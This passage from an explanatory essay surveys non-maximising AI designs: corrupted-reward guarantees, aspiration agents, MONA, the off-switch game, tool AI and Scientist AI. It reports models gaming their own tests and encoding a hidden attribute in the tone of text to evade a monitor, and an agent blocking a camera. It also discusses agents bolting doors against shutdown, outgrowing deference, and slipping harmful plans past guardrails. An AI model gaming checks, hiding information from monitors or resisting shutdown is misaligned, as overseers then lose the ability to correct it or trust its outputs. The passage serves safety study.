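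*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on imitating people. It considers an agent that sees rewards between 0 and 1, some of them false. The agent explores, lists every situation with an observed reward of at least δ, and picks one of them at random. Suppose a share κ of all situations have false rewards, and at least a share 1 − δ of situations have an observed reward of δ or more. The agent's average true reward, after exploration, is then at least

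$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{1-\delta}\right)$$

The guaranteed average true reward is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √κ, where κ is the fraction of situations with false rewards. The guarantee is then (1 − √κ)². If 1% of situations have false rewards, the agent should choose at random among those with a reward above 0.9, and its average true reward is at least 0.81. An ordinary reward-maximising agent can get almost no true reward here, because it may settle permanently on a false one. Choosing at random improves only the worst case. If chance had decided which situations were false, always picking the same high-reward situation would do as well on average.

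The assumption that high rewards are common fits easy tasks better than hard ones. If, in a hard task, one situation in a million is a real success and one in 100,000 has a false reward that looks just as good, a random pick from all these situations will have a false reward ten times out of eleven.

### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, designs agents that choose actions so that the expected total of some quantity *equals* a target number, called the aspiration. The exact target rules out getting as much as possible, which satisficing still permits because it only sets a minimum.

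The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state. If its world model is correct, it can meet the aspiration if and only if the target lies between those two totals for the starting state. The easiest method would be to toss a weighted coin to decide whether to minimise or maximise the total. SatisfIA points out that an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might then choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature matched the target.

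SatisfIA's algorithm therefore looks for less extreme actions. At each step, the agent picks one action with an expected total at or below the target and another with an expected total at or above it, then randomises between them so that the average expected total equals the target. After observing the result, it adjusts the target to the new situation.

In one of its examples, an agent goes to a market that sells apples in packs of three. Walking always gets it there in time, but public transport does so only two times out of three. At the market it can buy one pack or two. Suppose it wants an average of 3 apples and takes public transport. The lowest expected total is 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the highest is 2/3 × 6 = 4, so the target lies halfway between them. If the agent arrives in time, it aims halfway between 3 and 6, at 4.5, by buying one pack or two with equal probability. If it arrives late,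 it gets nothing. The average is therefore 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The method works because the agent keeps the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals, whatever happens. The agent calculates backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning, so it doesn't have to list every policy.

Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, will maximise a score, whereas many policies will meet a target. Designers can favour those that change little, behave predictably or give consistent results, and they have to make some such choice because the target alone guarantees very little. Suppose the broom aims at a 0.95 probability of a full cauldron. Pouring one measured load meets the target exactly. So does pouring without stopping 95.1% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, which nearly always floods the workshop.

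A target reduces the motive to resist shutdown only if the broom can reach it without resisting. In the earlier case, pouring straight away scores 0.792, because Mickey may switch the broom off, and bolting the door first scores 0.970. The broom can leave the door unbolted if its target is 0.79, but if its target is 0.95 and these are its only two actions, it has to bolt the door about 89% of the time.

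SatisfIA assumes that designers write the decision algorithm themselves and keep it separate from the learned world model, so that training can't replace it. This rules out a single large network that learns both to predict and to act. Its basic proof also assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state and a world model that predicts correctly.

### Approving one step at a time

The approval-directed agent, which Christiano proposed in 2014, estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It still maximises a score, but only for its current action, and doesn't plan for future ratings. If it takes a step towards a distant goal, that is because it expects the overseer would approve of that step now.

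The overseer is still a grader, so Turner's objection applies here. He thinks the problem is mild when the agent has a few simple actions, but if one action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that mislead whoever rates them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a with the highest reward in situation s plus expected later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

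$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; \big[\, r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The system can still act towards a distant goal, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence the present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that would raise its reward several steps later, even if nobody would notice.

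Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but did better on good tests that it never saw in training. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model wrote the tests.

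In another setting, the same model handled loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The conventionally trained model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. When the experimenters changed only the nationality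 on an application, this model's results became much worse, while the MONA model's didn't change. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. It still did so when there was some noise in the approval, though with more noise it needed a somewhat longer planning horizon. The approval came from the value of a policy that already behaved well. That value is easy to calculate on a small grid, but not for a problem nobody knows how to solve.

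The protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues also tried approving each rewritten loan application according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The system soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of the text. The overseer therefore has to judge each step by whether it looks sensible in advance, regardless of how it turns out.

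MONA gives up good strategies that people can't understand along with bad ones. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that top players first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They judged MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, which developers could still monitor.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming test, the model could still special-case the tests it had written, flatter the overseer, or describe a bad step persuasively. MONA only removes a reason for long schemes, so a model that had acquired a lasting goal in some other way might still pursue a long scheme.

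### A score the system is unsure of

Another approach keeps the maximisation and makes the system uncertain about its scoring function. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this as the *off-switch game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Write U for the value of the action to the person, with 0 for being switched off. If the person knows U and permits the action only when U is positive, then

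$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better option between acting and switching off. As in Good's theorem about free evidence, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it isn't sure whether U is positive. Unlike the suspend button, this design needs no separate score for obeying, because the person's decision to switch the robot off is evidence that the action was bad.

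Suppose pouring is worth 1 to Mickey if it goes well and −5 if he would object to it. The last column of the table shows how often Mickey could make the wrong decision, in either direction, before the broom would do better by ignoring him.

| Chance that Mickey would object | Score for acting at once | Score for waiting, if Mickey never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
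| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.5% |

As the broom becomes more certain, it gains less by waiting. Once its doubt falls to 0.1%, it waits only if Mickey errs less than about once in 200 decisions. If the delay also lowered the score by 0.01, the broom would already have stopped asking him.

Yudkowsky calls the resulting objection the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the person has information that it lacks. It could get that information by studying people, and once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to let anyone switch it off. This may not matter if it has learned the right scores, but people want an off switch mainly in case it has learned the wrong ones.

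The robot can become certain and wrong if the true scores aren't among the possibilities its designers gave it. A broom built without the possibility that floods matter will interpret Mickey's attempts to stop it as mistakes about the cauldron. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that programming mistakes of this kind can remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch game, a system therefore has a reason to defer while it is learning, but how long that period lasts depends on how well its designers described what it might learn.

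### Leaving the choice to people

A designer can also build a system that runs the same search as an agent but doesn't carry out the result. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a *tool* and suggested in 2012 that advanced AI might work like Google Maps. The program calculates the best route and displays it, and the user can look at alternatives, ask for a route without tolls, or ignore the advice.

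This gives people a chance to notice a bad plan. If the broom printed "pour without stopping", Mickey would probably realise that this would flood the floor. But the search still picks the plan with the highest score, so the user is protected only if they can recognise a bad plan. That is easy for a driver checking a route, but few people could do it for a 10,000-page factory design.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems used as tools would come to act on their own. Having a person approve every step slows a system down, so companies that let their systems act would outcompete those that didn't. Gwern also thought that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can run an experiment, look something up or choose which examples to learn from will often give better answers than one that can only process what people hand it. Companies have since given language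 models search engines, computers and the ability to run code, much as Gwern's argument suggested. But the argument is about incentives, and doesn't show that a tool would be dangerous if people kept it as a tool.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed removing the goal as well as the action. Their *Scientist AI* has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them, not just the most convenient one. The system does not score states of the world, so it has no incentive to favour one answer over another. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to carry out the proposal's research plan.

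In the broom example, a Scientist AI is only the outcome predictor. Mickey could ask it for the probability of a flood if the broom pours without stopping, and get the answer 0.9. But he could also recreate the original broom by writing a short program that gets the predicted probability of a full cauldron for each possible action and carries out the action with the highest one. A harmless predictor can therefore become part of a dangerous system, and a better predictor makes that system more capable.

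Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This seems a good use for a system that has no stake in the result, but it also makes the predictor a grader of the agent's plans. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, and an agent can submit 50,000 different harmful plans, at least one will almost certainly get through. An agent that doesn't search for harmful plans the guardrail would pass will seldom find one, so the guardrail's value depends partly on what the agent is trying to do.

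### Dangerous answers without an agent

A pseudonymous writer, Veedrac, argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that sufficiently good answers are dangerous even if the system giving them has no goals. The essay describes a fictional language model that only predicts text. It has no memory between questions, no information about the date, and can do no more than the equivalent of about ten seconds of thinking. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program.

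The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. To write this program, the model needs only the information that language models can write programs and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. It doesn't need a secret motive. In one version of the story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. In another, the user runs it, and some of the resulting programs start to keep records, coordinate and improve one another. Together they become a system that pursues paperclips without limit, although no single answer from the model was part of a larger scheme.

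Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the answers. Agents are effective, so any sufficiently good answer to a hard question is likely to involve them. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a factory, the model may help to invent machines that copy themselves, which someone could later misuse.

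One reader objected that the essay presents a high-level intuition as an argument, and called its claim that agency is independent of optimisation power clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. The story does skip the hard steps. The scripts have to keep running despite their own errors, find one another and improve, all with a model that can't think for more than ten seconds at a time. Veedrac asserts that they might do this but doesn't show how.

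The story also leaves unclear what the model's answers are optimal *for*. A model trained to predict text will tend to give the answer that a similar text would contain, whether or not that answer yields the most paperclips. A model trained on people's ratings will propose the program only if people tend to rate such answers highly. But training a model on how many paperclips its users ended up with would favour a program that gets more paperclips than the shops do, whether or not the model compared the two.
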